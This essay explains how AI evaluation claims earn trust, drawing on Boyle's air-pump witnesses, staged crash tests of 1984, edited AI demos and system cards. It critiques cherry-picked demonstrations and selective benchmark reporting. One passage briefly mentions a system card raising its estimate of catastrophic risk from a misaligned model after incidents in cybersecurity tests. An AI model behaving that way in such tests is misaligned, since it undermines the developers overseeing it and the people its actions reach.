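# How witnesses, demonstrations and reputation make AI evaluation results believable

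## Why evaluation results have to be taken on trust

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves in given circumstances. Typically, a researcher gives the system questions or tasks and counts how many answers are correct. Companies publish the results when they release a system, and customers, regulators and journalists rely on them. Very few of these readers ran the test or watched it run. They believe the results because a witness, meaning another person or organization, observed or repeated the test and reported what happened.

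Scientists have been in the same position for centuries. Much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from historians who studied a 1660s dispute about an air pump.

### The parts of an evaluation claim

An evaluation claim is a statement that a named AI system, tested in a stated way, performed at a stated level. An invented example is "Model A solved 83% of 200 programming problems, so it can do the work of a junior programmer." Such a claim has seven parts, some of which are usually left out of the announcement. A reader who has only the announcement faces a different obstacle in checking each part.

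- The model version. A company may run several versions under one product name and replace one with another without notice. An outsider who types a question into the public service cannot tell whether the version that answers is the one that the company tested.
- The surrounding software. The harness is the program that gives the model its questions, collects the answers and computes the score. It also fixes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use and the time it may take. Outsiders often lack the company's harness, and so cannot tell how much of the score is due to it.
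- The questions. If the company keeps them secret, nobody outside can judge whether they are hard or even sensible. If they are public, the model may have met them in training, and an outsider without the training data cannot find out.
- The number of attempts. Suppose Model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try. If the testers allow five tries and count a problem as solved when any of them works, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The company could truthfully report either number. A reader who sees only the 83% cannot work back to the 30% without knowing the rule.
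- The grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. Graders make mistakes, and only someone with the answers in hand can count them.
- The score. Anyone with the graded answers can redo the sum. An outsider has the total alone, and does not know how many earlier runs the company made before it chose one to publish.
- The conclusion drawn. Doing a junior programmer's work is a much larger thing than solving 200 set problems. Here a reader can at least object from an armchair, but to judge how well the problems resemble the work one would still have to see them.

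An outsider with money and skill can rely less on trust by paying for access to the model and running a public test on it. That person becomes a witness, but everyone else still has to decide whether to believe one more report.

### When relying on others is rational

Is a belief of this kind rational, or only convenient? The philosopher John Hardwig began *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

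Hardwig considered two people, A and B. A has evidence for a proposition. B does not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, for instance because B knows that A made the necessary inquiry. Hardwig held that B then has good reasons to believe the proposition too, even if B could never make the inquiry, cannot judge A's evidence and might not understand it. His main argument was that denying this has an absurd consequence. People in a complex society collectively know far more that bears on any belief than one person could learn, so if B's belief is irrational, people become less rational as their society learns more. Those who insisted on checking everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than their neighbours.

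Experts take most of what they use on trust. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics article with 99 authors. According to one of them, William Bugg, building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The collaboration then split into five groups, which went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article, and no single university could have done the experiment. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the whole group and not to any one member. A big AI evaluation, where one team writes the questions and another builds the harness, raises the same puzzle on a smaller scale.

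Hardwig accepted that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is protecting colleagues or is giving way to pressure from others in the field. He observed that such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to fellow experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments rather than only accept or reject them. A company reporting its own product's score plainly has a stake. A reader can ask a second expert about the first, but the reader is then relying on the second expert too, and someone in the chain must still have the evidence.

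Hardwig maintained that A's word gives B a reason to believe the proposition but no evidence for it, since hearing about A does not strengthen the case for the proposition. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Ben Almassi rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees with Hardwig about how much experts depend on one another. Almassi's position is more useful for judging test results, because if a witness's report is evidence, one can ask how strong it is and how much a second report adds.

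### Boyle's air pump

Robert Boyle, a natural philosopher and a son of the Earl of Cork, had to answer those questions in practice. In 1658 and 1659 the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex and Boyle's assistant Robert Hooke built him a machine to pump the air out of a glass globe of about 30 quarts. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes how it worked. Below the globe sat a brass cylinder with a piston. The operator drew the piston down and opened a stopcock to let some air from the globe into the cylinder, then closed the stopcock, removed a valve and pushed the piston up to expel that air. Each round took more force than the last. Keeping the air out afterwards was even harder. Boyle sealed the lid with a plaster called diachylon, used salad oil around the piston and had a recipe for mending cracks in the glass with quicklime, cheese scrapings and water.

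In the trial he cared about most, Boyle lowered a barometer, an upside-down tube of mercury standing in a dish of mercury, into the globe. As he pumped, the mercury fell from about 29 inches to about one inch. He had expected a fall because he thought air pressure held the mercury up, and he attributed the last inch to a small leak. In another trial he hung two polished marble discs in the globe, stuck together, and expected them to separate once the air was gone. When they didn't, he blamed the leak again and kept his theory. Boyle was right about air pressure, but he had now used the leak to explain both a success and a failure, and an experiment tests a claim only if its outcome could count against it. A developer whose model scores badly can likewise blame the evaluation harness.

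Boyle tried to make experimental results believable by multiplying witnesses. According to the historian Steven Shapin's reconstruction in *Pump and Circumstance* (1984), Boyle's programme did not yet count an experience as a matter of fact if only one man had witnessed it. It became one when many had shared it, and in principle when anybody could. Shapin distinguishes three "technologies" that served this end. The material technology was the air pump. The literary technology was a way of writing that made the pump's effects known to people who had not seen them. The social technology was a set of conventions for how experimenters should treat each other and each other's claims, such as criticizing a finding without attacking the character of the person who reported it.

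The simplest way to get more witnesses was to perform experiments in front of other people. Boyle told readers of his first book of air-pump trials, in 1660, that he had tried many of them in front of "Ingenious Men". At the Royal Society, the London club of experimenters founded that year, Hooke drew up a rule that some of those present should sign the record of each experiment. Some witnesses counted for more than others. For the mercury trial Boyle named three mathematicians, John Wallis, Seth Ward and Christopher Wren, and said he was glad of such "judicious and illustrious witnesses". He wrote that a good witness needed knowledge of the matter and faithfulness in reporting it. In practice, Shapin notes, people judged both by the ordinary social standards of the time, under which an Oxford professor was more believable than an Oxfordshire peasant. A professor probably did know more about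 barometers, but rank is weaker evidence of honesty than of knowledge.

Boyle also wanted others to repeat the work. He wrote the 1660 book as a letter to his nephew, with enough instruction for him to do the experiments himself. Hardly anyone managed it, because the pump was expensive and unreliable. Shapin's list of all the pumps known from the decade after its invention is short. The Royal Society had Boyle's original, Boyle had one or two newer ones, the Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens built one in The Hague, and an academy in Paris had another. There was probably one in Cambridge and possibly one in Halifax. In the preface to his second book, *A Continuation of New Experiments Physico-Mechanical* (1669), Boyle admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only "one or two" pumps fit to work, and of as few new experiments by their owners. By the mid-1670s he was recording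 small details because he doubted that anyone would ever repeat the trials.

Boyle wrote long instructions for his air pump, but Shapin and Schaffer, in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, found that nobody in the period built a version from the text alone. Huygens built his after watching the London trials in the spring of 1661. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento in Florence had full written accounts, but neither built one. Finished copies were also hard to check. The only way to tell whether a new pump worked was to see whether it produced Boyle's effects, but a sceptic who doubted those effects needed a working pump to test them. The sociologist H. M. Collins calls this problem the "experimenters' regress". When Huygens reported that a column of water stayed up in the tube when, by Boyle's theory, it should have fallen, Boyle questioned "only the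 staunchness of his pump". English experimenters accepted the effect as a fact after Huygens came to London and produced it there with Hooke. People who repeat AI tests face the same problem when two scores disagree and nobody knows which harness is at fault.

Boyle's remaining method was to write reports so detailed that readers could picture a test they had not seen, and feel no need to have been there or to repeat it. Shapin, who coined the term virtual witnessing for this, thinks it was the most powerful of the three methods because there is no limit to the number of readers. Boyle wrote long sentences full of circumstantial detail, and apologised for them. He paid for shaded engravings of the actual pump, one of which shows a dead mouse in the globe, although a diagram would have been cheaper. He described his failures, partly to reassure beginners and partly because a man who reports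 his failures seems unlikely to be hiding anything. He used "perhaps" and "it seems" when discussing causes, stated what had happened without such qualifiers, and visibly separated the two on the page. Researchers still follow some of these habits when they write up AI tests.

Readers of a detailed report still depend on the person who wrote it. As Shapin points out, no account can include every circumstance that might affect an experiment, so even when Boyle wrote thousands of words, he was choosing which details to report.

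### Hobbes's objections

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the enterprise in a dialogue published in August 1661. He asked why only about fifty men attended the Society's meetings, and whether anyone who wished to could come and give an opinion of what he saw. Hobbes made his imaginary experimenter concede that the place was not public, and concluded that its "master" could make a hundred men out of the fifty if he pleased. His figure of fifty was about right. The Society had set a limit of fifty-five members in December 1660, not counting barons and above, but Shapin and Schaffer record that it soon relaxed the rule and had 115 fellows by May 1663.

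Admitting the public would not have satisfied him. Unless every member saw an effect at the same moment, some had to rely on what others reported, and the Society had to weigh testimony like any reader of travellers' tales.

Hobbes also said that the pump leaked. He argued that the leather on the piston could not touch the brass at every point, that pumping stretched the cylinder slightly, and that hard specks could lodge between the two surfaces and hold them apart. He concluded that the globe was never empty. Finally, he objected to long series of experiments. He took philosophy to be reasoning from causes to effects or from effects to causes, and if a person could discover a cause this way, he thought one experiment was enough and more were a waste of effort. Marcus Adams, in *Natural Philosophy, Geometry, and Deduction in the Hobbes-Boyle Debate*, interprets Hobbes's criticisms through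 his view of how natural philosophy relates to geometry. Boyle had given up on geometric certainty in physical science and asked only for a high degree of probability.

Hobbes's strongest criticisms were of the pump itself. From late 1661 Boyle planned a new pump whose cylinder lay under water to keep air from getting past the piston, and in July 1662 the Society sent its own machine to a workman to make the piston and cylinder fit properly. Shapin and Schaffer observe that the changes to the English pumps and to Huygens's were just those that Hobbes's criticisms called for. The experimenters nevertheless kept him out of their discussions. A leak does not prove his larger conclusion that the globe was always full, and a mercury column that drops 28 inches is a good reason to think most of the air had gone. Yet a hostile reader with no access to the machine had found real faults in it from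 a description, which is a fair argument for publishing descriptions.

Historians still argue about this episode. The University of Oxford's *Historians of Science David Wootton and Michael Hunter review the controversial book* discusses Shapin and Schaffer's thesis that the validity of experimental findings depends on the scientific culture that produces them. A reader can doubt that thesis and still accept their record of who saw the pump work and who failed to build one.

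### How much several witnesses add

Boyle defended his reliance on witnesses by pointing to the criminal courts. One witness's testimony was not enough to convict a man of murder, but the testimony of two equally credible witnesses ordinarily was, because two accounts that were each only probable could together amount to a "moral certainty" on which a judge might pass a death sentence. Thomas Sprat, who wrote the Royal Society's early history, went further and argued that if courts settled matters of life and property on the word of two or three witnesses, the word of sixty or a hundred should satisfy anybody about an experiment.

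Neither man put numbers to the idea, but it is easy to do. A likelihood ratio states how many times more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a witness who checks a true claim confirms it 90% of the time, and that a witness who checks a false claim also confirms it 30% of the time, through carelessness or wishful thinking. A confirmation is then three times as probable when the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The rule for using it is short:

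odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

If a claim has even odds of being true, one confirmation raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A second witness raises them to 9 to 1 and a third to 27 to 1, which is 96%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Three such witnesses would all confirm 729 of 1,000 true claims (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 27 of 1,000 false ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

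The starting odds also matter. A reader who initially gave the claim a one in ten chance of being true should put the odds at 3 to 1 in its favor after the same three confirmations.

This multiplication assumes that the witnesses are independent, meaning that one could be wrong without the other being wrong for the same reason. If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first told them, their reports add no evidence and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Hardwig's remark that the case for a proposition gets no stronger when B learns of A's evidence is right when B only repeats that evidence. The same point limits virtual witnessing. Ten thousand readers could picture Boyle's experiment and believe its result, but the only evidence was still the testimony of Boyle and the people who had been in the room.

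Most real witnesses fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that one false claim in ten has a fault that misleads everyone who checks it, such as test questions that leaked into the model's training data. If the witnesses' other mistakes are unrelated, and each witness still confirms 30% of false claims overall, three confirmations have a joint likelihood ratio of about 6.6.

| Who confirms the claim | Odds, starting from 1 to 1 | Probability that it is true |
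|---|---|---|
| One witness | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent witnesses | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent witnesses | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three witnesses, one repeated source | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Three witnesses who partly share a fault | 6.6 to 1 | 87% |

In the last case, adding more witnesses of the same kind soon stops helping. Ten confirmations out of ten would give only about 3.5 to 1. Ten witnesses who each miss a true result one time in ten should seldom all confirm it, so when all ten agree, the common fault becomes a more likely explanation. Sprat's sixty or a hundred witnesses would have been worth less than he supposed if they had all looked at the same leaking pump.

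The figures of 90% and 30% are only illustrative, and a reader of a real evaluation will rarely know the true ones. But they show that a witness's usefulness depends on how much more likely they are to confirm a true claim than a false one. Someone who would confirm any claim, true or false, has a likelihood ratio of 1, so their confirmation doesn't change the odds, whatever their rank or fame. Boyle's two requirements both affect this ratio, because ignorance and dishonesty each make a witness more likely to confirm something false.

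Witnesses to an AI test can share a fault in any of the seven parts of an evaluation claim. Three laboratories that run the same harness on the same questions will probably catch an invented score or an arithmetic error. But if the harness's grader accepts wrong answers, all three will report the same inflated score. Agreement from a laboratory that writes its own questions and grades them in its own way is stronger evidence, because any error it made would have to have a different cause.

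## What a public demonstration shows and what it hides

The Royal Society could fit a few dozen witnesses around an air pump. A company with a stage and a video stream can reach millions, but they see only what the company chose to show. If it left out something important, every viewer is misled in the same way, so a bigger audience adds no evidence.

### From choosing the task to drawing the conclusion

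A demonstration shows a system at work to convince an audience, and the presenter usually expects the outcome. Suppose a company wants to show an AI agent booking a holiday. Its staff choose the trip, knowing which airline websites confuse the agent. They rehearse and reword the request when the agent fails, and after a few days they may have a wording that nearly always works. The audience never hears about the failures. On the day, the agent is operated by a practised employee who knows how to phrase follow-up questions so that the agent can handle them. The audience watches a screen for two minutes, and if it is watching a recording, an editor may have cut the pauses and mistakes. After seeing the agent book one trip, the audience usually concludes that it can book trips in general, even if nobody on stage said so.

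People can rehearse a public demonstration without lying. A physics lecturer practises a trick with magnets before class, for example, and the students still learn something true from it. But a rehearsed demonstration can mislead an audience that mistakes it for a test.

Harry Collins, the sociologist who named the experimenters' regress, distinguished experiments from displays in a 1988 article, *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity*. In an experiment, the outcome is uncertain and specialists argue about what it means. In a display, the presenter has already made the effect reliable and performs it for an audience. Collins studied two crashes staged in 1984, one in Britain and one in California.

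### The train and the nuclear flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in thick steel containers called flasks. In over 20 years it had made more than 7,000 journeys without an accident that released radioactivity. People still worried, partly because engineers had tested the flasks with scale models and at impact speeds well below those of a real train crash. So the board decided to crash a train into a full-size flask on television.

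The preparation took about four years. *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, by Blythe, Hart and colleagues, who worked for the board and its consulting engineers, reports more than a hundred tests on components, models and other test pieces. The team used computer models and quarter-scale crashes to predict how the real flask would behave, and worked out which position would damage it most. They set the flask in that position, with the joint between lid and body facing the locomotive, a valve in the impact zone and the lid bolts in line with the tow-hook, rather than turning the lid away to make success easier.

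On 17 July 1984 a diesel locomotive hit the flask at 100 miles an hour in front of 2,000 people in grandstands. The Railway Magazine's *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train* records that the organizers had timed the impact for the television news and had a spare locomotive ready. Anti-nuclear protesters got through the fence and delayed the test by about nine minutes. A British Rail report, *C.E.G.B. flask test project* (1984) by A. H. Collins (a different Collins), contrasts the eight minutes between the train's release and the impact with the 18 months of planning, testing and preparation that preceded them.

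The crash wrecked the locomotive, but the flask, which the engineers had pressurized to 0.69 megapascals, lost at most 0.002 megapascals. The board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote him from the board's own film of the demonstration, *Operation Smash Hit*.

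Spectators could not see that the crash put less force on the flask than the drop test required by regulations. The engineers' instruments recorded a peak force of 29 meganewtons in the crash, compared with 75 when they had dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto a rigid target. The force was lower partly because the locomotive crumpled and absorbed much of the energy, which also produced the wreckage that impressed the spectators. Felton (2026), in *On July 17, 1984, Millions Of People Tuned In*, concludes that the crash taught little that conventional tests could not have. Its purpose was to persuade, and protests against the transports later died down, though Felton doubts that anyone can say how many minds the crash changed.

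Critics could accept everything on the film and still reject Marshall's conclusion. In Collins's account, the environmental group Greenpeace argued that the board had picked a collision it knew the flask would survive, and that a flask thrown against a bridge abutment might fare worse. Blythe and colleagues had addressed this objection by studying impacts on rock, concrete and brickwork, including buttresses, and surveying the rail routes for hazards. They judged an accident as damaging as the nine-metre drop to be extremely unlikely. That judgement is only as reliable as the survey and models behind it, and spectators could not check either by watching the crash.

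### The airliner and the kerosene

When a crash tears open an aircraft's fuel tank, the rushing air turns the kerosene into a fine mist that ignites as a fireball. The chemical company ICI had developed an additive, FM-9, that keeps spilled fuel in coarser drops, which are harder to light. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering a rule on the treated fuel and wanted evidence for it. The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) gives the program's original aim as demonstrating the fuel's effectiveness, which suggests that the planners already expected it to work.

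The FAA and NASA converted an old Boeing 720 to fly by remote control. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009) reports 14 practice flights with safety pilots aboard and 69 controlled landing approaches. On the last flight, the empty aircraft was supposed to land on a dry lakebed in California with its wheels up and wings level, then slide straight into eight steel posts that would cut open the wings.

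On 1 December 1984, the aircraft's left wing hit the ground first, more than 400 feet short of the target. The aircraft swung partly sideways as it slid, and one of the posts went into a running engine. Fire broke out about a seventh of a second later. The right wing broke off, a fireball covered the fuselage, and firefighters took more than an hour to put the fire out. To anyone who saw the film, it looked as if the fuel had failed. The FAA gave up trying to make airlines use it.

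Many of the specialists interpreted the same film differently. Ten months later, at a meeting recorded in the FAA's *Proceedings of Fuel Safety Workshop* (1985), the agency's William Westfield argued that the first flames came from engine oil, hydraulic fluid and fuel that the engine's equipment had already turned back into something close to ordinary kerosene. The fireball lifted after eight or nine seconds and left the aircraft's skin sooty but intact. The fire that destroyed the cabin got in from below, through holes the posts had cut and a cargo door that had come open. Westfield's team later exposed a fuselage section to both fuels. Burning kerosene got through it within two seconds, while the treated fuel had not got through the front surface after twelve.

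The team also reviewed past accidents. Of the 72 with enough information to judge, none resembled the crash as it happened, and 13 resembled the crash as planned. The engineers estimated that the additive could have prevented 345 of the 347 deaths from fire. But they wrote the criteria for that estimate after the failure, and they assumed the fuel would be fully effective wherever they expected it to help. The one full-scale crash had not met the conditions under which they expected it to help, so it could not support the estimate.

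Boyle blamed a leak when his marble discs failed to separate, and blaming the sideways slide looks similar, but Westfield's team tested this explanation. They released the fuel around a small jet engine in a fast airstream, first with the engine turned 38 degrees and then with it straight. The fuel burned both times. The engineers attributed the second fire to fuel entering the engine, which had not happened in the crash, and after further runs they still held the slide mainly responsible. They also found that the exhaust of a running engine can break up the treated fuel until it burns like ordinary kerosene, a problem they had not considered before. Specialists learned more from the failed demonstration than from the successful one in Britain.

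Several people at the workshop complained about how much influence the pictures had. Charles Rivers of ICI, which was selling the additive, said the television films should not end a promising programme. An engineer from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas warned against dropping safety fuels because of an "undesirable perception" of the crash. The airlines' representative wanted to settle the matter quickly, for reasons unrelated to the fireball. Several studies had put the cost of the fuel at a few times its benefit, and the fuel might make ordinary flights less safe.

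By Collins's distinction, the flask crash was a display that viewers took for an experiment. The kerosene crash began as a display and became an experiment when the aircraft left its course. Both looked conclusive on television. Collins calls the few specialists who can contest a result its "core set", and in each case they knew about choices and doubts that the footage didn't show.

### One success out of how many tries

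A presenter can also choose which result to show. An AI agent that completes a task on 20% of tries will succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A company that films ten tries and publishes only the best one can therefore usually show a success, even though the agent fails 80% of the time.

A likelihood ratio measures how much this weakens the evidence. We can compare the 20% agent with one that succeeds 90% of the time. If the company has to show its first try, a success is 4.5 times as likely from the better agent (0.9 ÷ 0.2). If it can choose which of ten tries to show, the better agent will almost certainly succeed at least once and the worse one will do so 89% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.1. A viewer could learn much about reliability only from the first-try film, even if the two films were identical. If the company announced three tries in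 advance and all succeeded, the ratio would be about 91.

### What an unbroken run leaves open

Even an honest run of successes is compatible with a higher failure rate than most people expect. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run one time in twenty. For all but short runs, this rate is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians say that, at 95% confidence, the failure rate may be as high as about 3/*n*.

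| Successes without a failure | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | too few to use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

An agent that books ten trips on stage without a mistake could therefore still get a quarter of later bookings wrong. A customer planning 1,000 bookings should allow for the possibility of about 260 failures. The rule also assumes that the presenter hasn't left out any failed attempts and that later tasks are like the ones on stage.

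The flask crash was a single success, which on its own is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%. Nobody believed the rate was that high, because the engineers also had the drop tests and an understanding of how steel behaves. The 7,000 uneventful journeys limit the chance of a release to about one journey in 2,300, but only for the kind of journey the flasks had been making. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI agent will behave on a new task, so there is less to support conclusions drawn from a handful of successes on stage.

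### Edited, live and counted AI results

Google's December 2023 video introducing its Gemini model is the standard example of an edited demonstration. In it, a person draws a duck and plays rock, paper, scissors in front of a camera while Gemini seems to watch and chat. Google had actually given the model still pictures and typed prompts, and the prompt for rock, paper, scissors included a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, and it published the real prompts in a blog post, but most viewers read neither. The model did recognize the game from pictures, but that was a smaller achievement than holding a conversation about live video, which AI assistants have since become able to do.

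A live audience at least sees an attempt that nobody selected afterwards. At Meta's conference in September 2025, the cook Jack Mancuso asked the assistant in a pair of smart glasses how to start a steak sauce. It told him he had already combined the base ingredients, which he had not, and went on to a later step. Mancuso blamed the wifi. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later said that the spoken command had started the assistant on every pair of glasses in the building, and that they had all sent their requests to one development server. He said the demonstration had worked in rehearsal, when there were fewer glasses in the room. His explanation is plausible, and it would make this a fault of the staging more than of the product. But outsiders could not check it, and could see only that a rehearsed task had failed when conditions changed.

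A company can avoid much of this by publishing its failures along with its successes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports a working binder for 14 of 15 targets and 354 confirmed hits among 1,320 designs. The first result sounds better but is less informative, because with an average of 88 designs per target, even a method that worked only 5% of the time would have a 99% chance of finding at least one binder for a typical target. The second result is a success rate of 27%, which readers can compare with the 10 to 15% usual in the field.

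According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the designs. Their tests could confirm that the proteins bound to their targets, but not how much help Claude had received. The article mentions that the models worked from a long prompt. An agent that follows long instructions has still done something useful, but some of the expertise may have come from whoever wrote them. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, expects that laboratories will have to decide how much autonomy to give such models.

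### The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system

A month later the same question caused a public argument. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found an unknown enzyme system next to a pattern similar to CRISPR, the repeated DNA in bacteria that became the basis of modern gene editing. It said Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists", but it also described a new way of doing biology in which agents work with humans at every step. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and readers tended to remember the first. In Smithsonian magazine, Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) said the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

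Some 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they found 3,500 candidates, all built around enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, adds that one agent spotted the repeats by eye. A search is supposed to discard candidates, so the discarded ones don't make the discovery less real if the enzyme system is in the database. They would matter to somebody who wanted to know how often such a search finds anything useful, and in this case nobody yet knew what the system did.

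The objection came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, Mestre said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched that research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them. The argument was still going on in October, when Hunt covered it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

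If the Copenhagen team and Anthropic's team worked independently, their agreement makes it more probable that the enzyme system exists. The Copenhagen work also means that Anthropic's team was not the first to notice the system. The match is weak evidence for or against the claim that Claude worked with little guidance, because a well-guided search and a capable unguided one could both end at the same stretch of DNA. Mestre was inferring guidance from the result, while Anthropic's staff had witnessed the work but had a product to promote. A complete log would be better evidence than either side's word, but it would have to include every prompt and every abandoned run, and show who chose the family of enzymes to search. Anthropic modified its post on 7 October, two weeks after the story began, and kept the sentence about high-level direction.

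### What a single success can settle

One genuine demonstration is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot be done, however many failures came before it. Before the kerosene crash, the Boeing became the first aircraft to fly on the treated fuel alone, flying toward the lakebed for nine minutes with all four engines running normally. This showed that an airliner can fly on the fuel, though Rivers pointed out that the fire had overshadowed the result.

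A demonstration has to be genuine to prove that a system can do something. Google's video could not have refuted the claim that Gemini was unable to chat about live video, because the conversation on the screen never took place.

Rare successes matter most when a user can keep trying. If an AI system breaks into a protected computer on only 1% of attempts, an attacker who can make 300 separate attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once. Someone who wants to know whether a dangerous ability exists can therefore learn a lot from a selected success, even though a customer would learn almost nothing from it about reliability.

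The other good defence is to let a sceptic pick the task. Suppose an audience might care about 100 tasks and the system can do 20 of them. A presenter who knows which 20 can show a success every time, while a sceptic who picks at random will see one only a fifth of the time. Three different random picks will all succeed less than 1% of the time. The presenter also loses the benefit of rehearsal, provided nobody can adjust the system after hearing the choice. Contests with outside judges use this principle, and so do customers who try a product on their own work.

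An expert can choose a better test than one picked at random. A fuel engineer might have asked to see the additive spilled beside a running engine, and Greenpeace would presumably have chosen a bridge abutment instead of a locomotive. Passing a task that an informed opponent expected the system to fail is strong evidence. If the system fails, the audience learns about a weak spot but little about ordinary use, because opponents also choose tasks that favor their side. Both sides can avoid this bias by agreeing on a list of tasks beforehand and drawing from it at random.

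## What a written report lets its readers check

Most people learn about an AI result by reading a report of the test. Boyle's method of virtual witnessing lets readers picture a test, but doesn't necessarily let them check it. To check it, they need specific facts, many of them dull, which a striking report may leave out.

### Release posts, cards and papers

A developer usually announces a model in a release post, which is a web page with a table of scores and some impressive examples. The supporting detail goes into a longer document. Researchers at Google proposed one format, the model card, in 2019. Model cards originally filled a page or two and covered what a model was for, how its makers had tested it and where it did badly. A system card also covers the safeguards and software around the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, one of its 2026 models, has 194 pages. Some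 developers also write research papers, which should describe a method well enough for specialists to repeat it. Other researchers may review these papers before publication.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that companies once relied on peer-reviewed papers to establish what their models can do, but now rely mainly on press releases and blog posts. Most readers therefore see the table of scores without the conditions under which the models were tested.

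System cards sometimes include findings that reflect badly on the company's own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company has little to gain by inventing such an admission, so it is better evidence than the company's praise of its model. Readers still cannot check the estimate itself, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

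### What a reader needs to reconstruct a test

A reader needs nine things from the report to reconstruct a test. Most of the examples below come from the Opus 5 card, where Anthropic recorded many small decisions that changed scores.

- The exact model and its settings. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a safety filter could pass a question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests other companies' models, recorded this in about 8% of its test tasks, so the resulting score belonged to two models. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on one web-search test at an effort setting it had not released, which no customer could have repeated.
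- The prompts. BenchCAD is a public test in which a model writes code to reproduce a machine part from pictures. Its published instructions had mixed up the four camera positions. Anthropic's staff could read the instructions and found the mistake, and the public version now includes their correction.
- The tools. Opus 5 answered 29.6% of questions about specialized charts correctly without tools, and 83.0% when it could crop the images and run code.
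- The number of attempts. On a test of everyday computer tasks, Anthropic reported a success rate of 70.57% and stated the rule behind it: first attempts only, averaged over five runs.
- The exclusions. In a chemistry test, 10 of 1,260 attempts ran out of time, and Anthropic left them out of a score of 61.6%. A reader can work out that this hardly matters, since counting all ten as failures gives 61.1%. In another test, models rebuild a program from its compiled version. Anthropic dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program failed too many of the checks. That is a sensible reason, but a score of 60% on the remaining 166 tasks could correspond to anything from 50% to 67% on all 200.
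- The grader. For a test of long research reports, Anthropic replaced the original grading model, which was no longer available, with one of its own. The test's makers had found that changing the grader can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. Anthropic therefore warned readers not to compare its scores with the published ones.
- The uncertainty. Anthropic averaged several scores over five runs and gave 95% confidence intervals, but it ran one test of 42 languages only once.
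- The failures, including those of the harness. Earlier Claude models sometimes forgot the tags that marked where a research report began and ended, and the harness then scored a complete report as empty.
- Sample transcripts, which are full records of what the model did. They are most useful if somebody picks them at random. A reader who examines 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no grading errors can put the error rate below about 3%, by the same rule that applies to an unbroken run of successes. If the company picks the 100 answers, the reader learns only that it had 100 good ones.

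With this information a reader can find some mistakes without running anything. For instance, Anthropic's BenchCAD chart compares Claude models tested on 1,000 randomly chosen files with an OpenAI model tested on all 17,900. Anthropic labelled the difference, so a reader can ask whether it matters. It probably doesn't matter much, because in Anthropic's experience scores on the smaller set come within 0.01 of those on the full set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

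### Which results developers announce

A release post can describe every test accurately and still mislead through its choice of tests. Suppose two models are equally good and each wins half of all benchmarks by luck. A company that runs 20 unrelated benchmarks has a 99% chance of finding at least five that its own model wins, and it can report only those five.

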